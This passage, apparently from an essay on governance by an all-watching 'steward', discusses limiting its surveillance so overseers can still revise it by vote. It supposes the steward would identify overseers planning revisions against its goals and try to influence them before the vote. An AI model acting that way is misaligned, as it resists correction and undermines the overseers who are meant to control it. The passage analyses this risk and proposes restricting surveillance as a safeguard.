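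They also argue that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change it by voting. But a steward that watched everyone would also watch the overseers. It could learn which of them meant to vote for a revision that conflicted with its goals, and try to influence them before the vote. The overseers could limit this danger by restricting the steward's surveillance to the materials and equipment that nuclear and biological weapons require. They would then have to accept that some states could still threaten them with sabotage or murder, and decide in advance how to respond.
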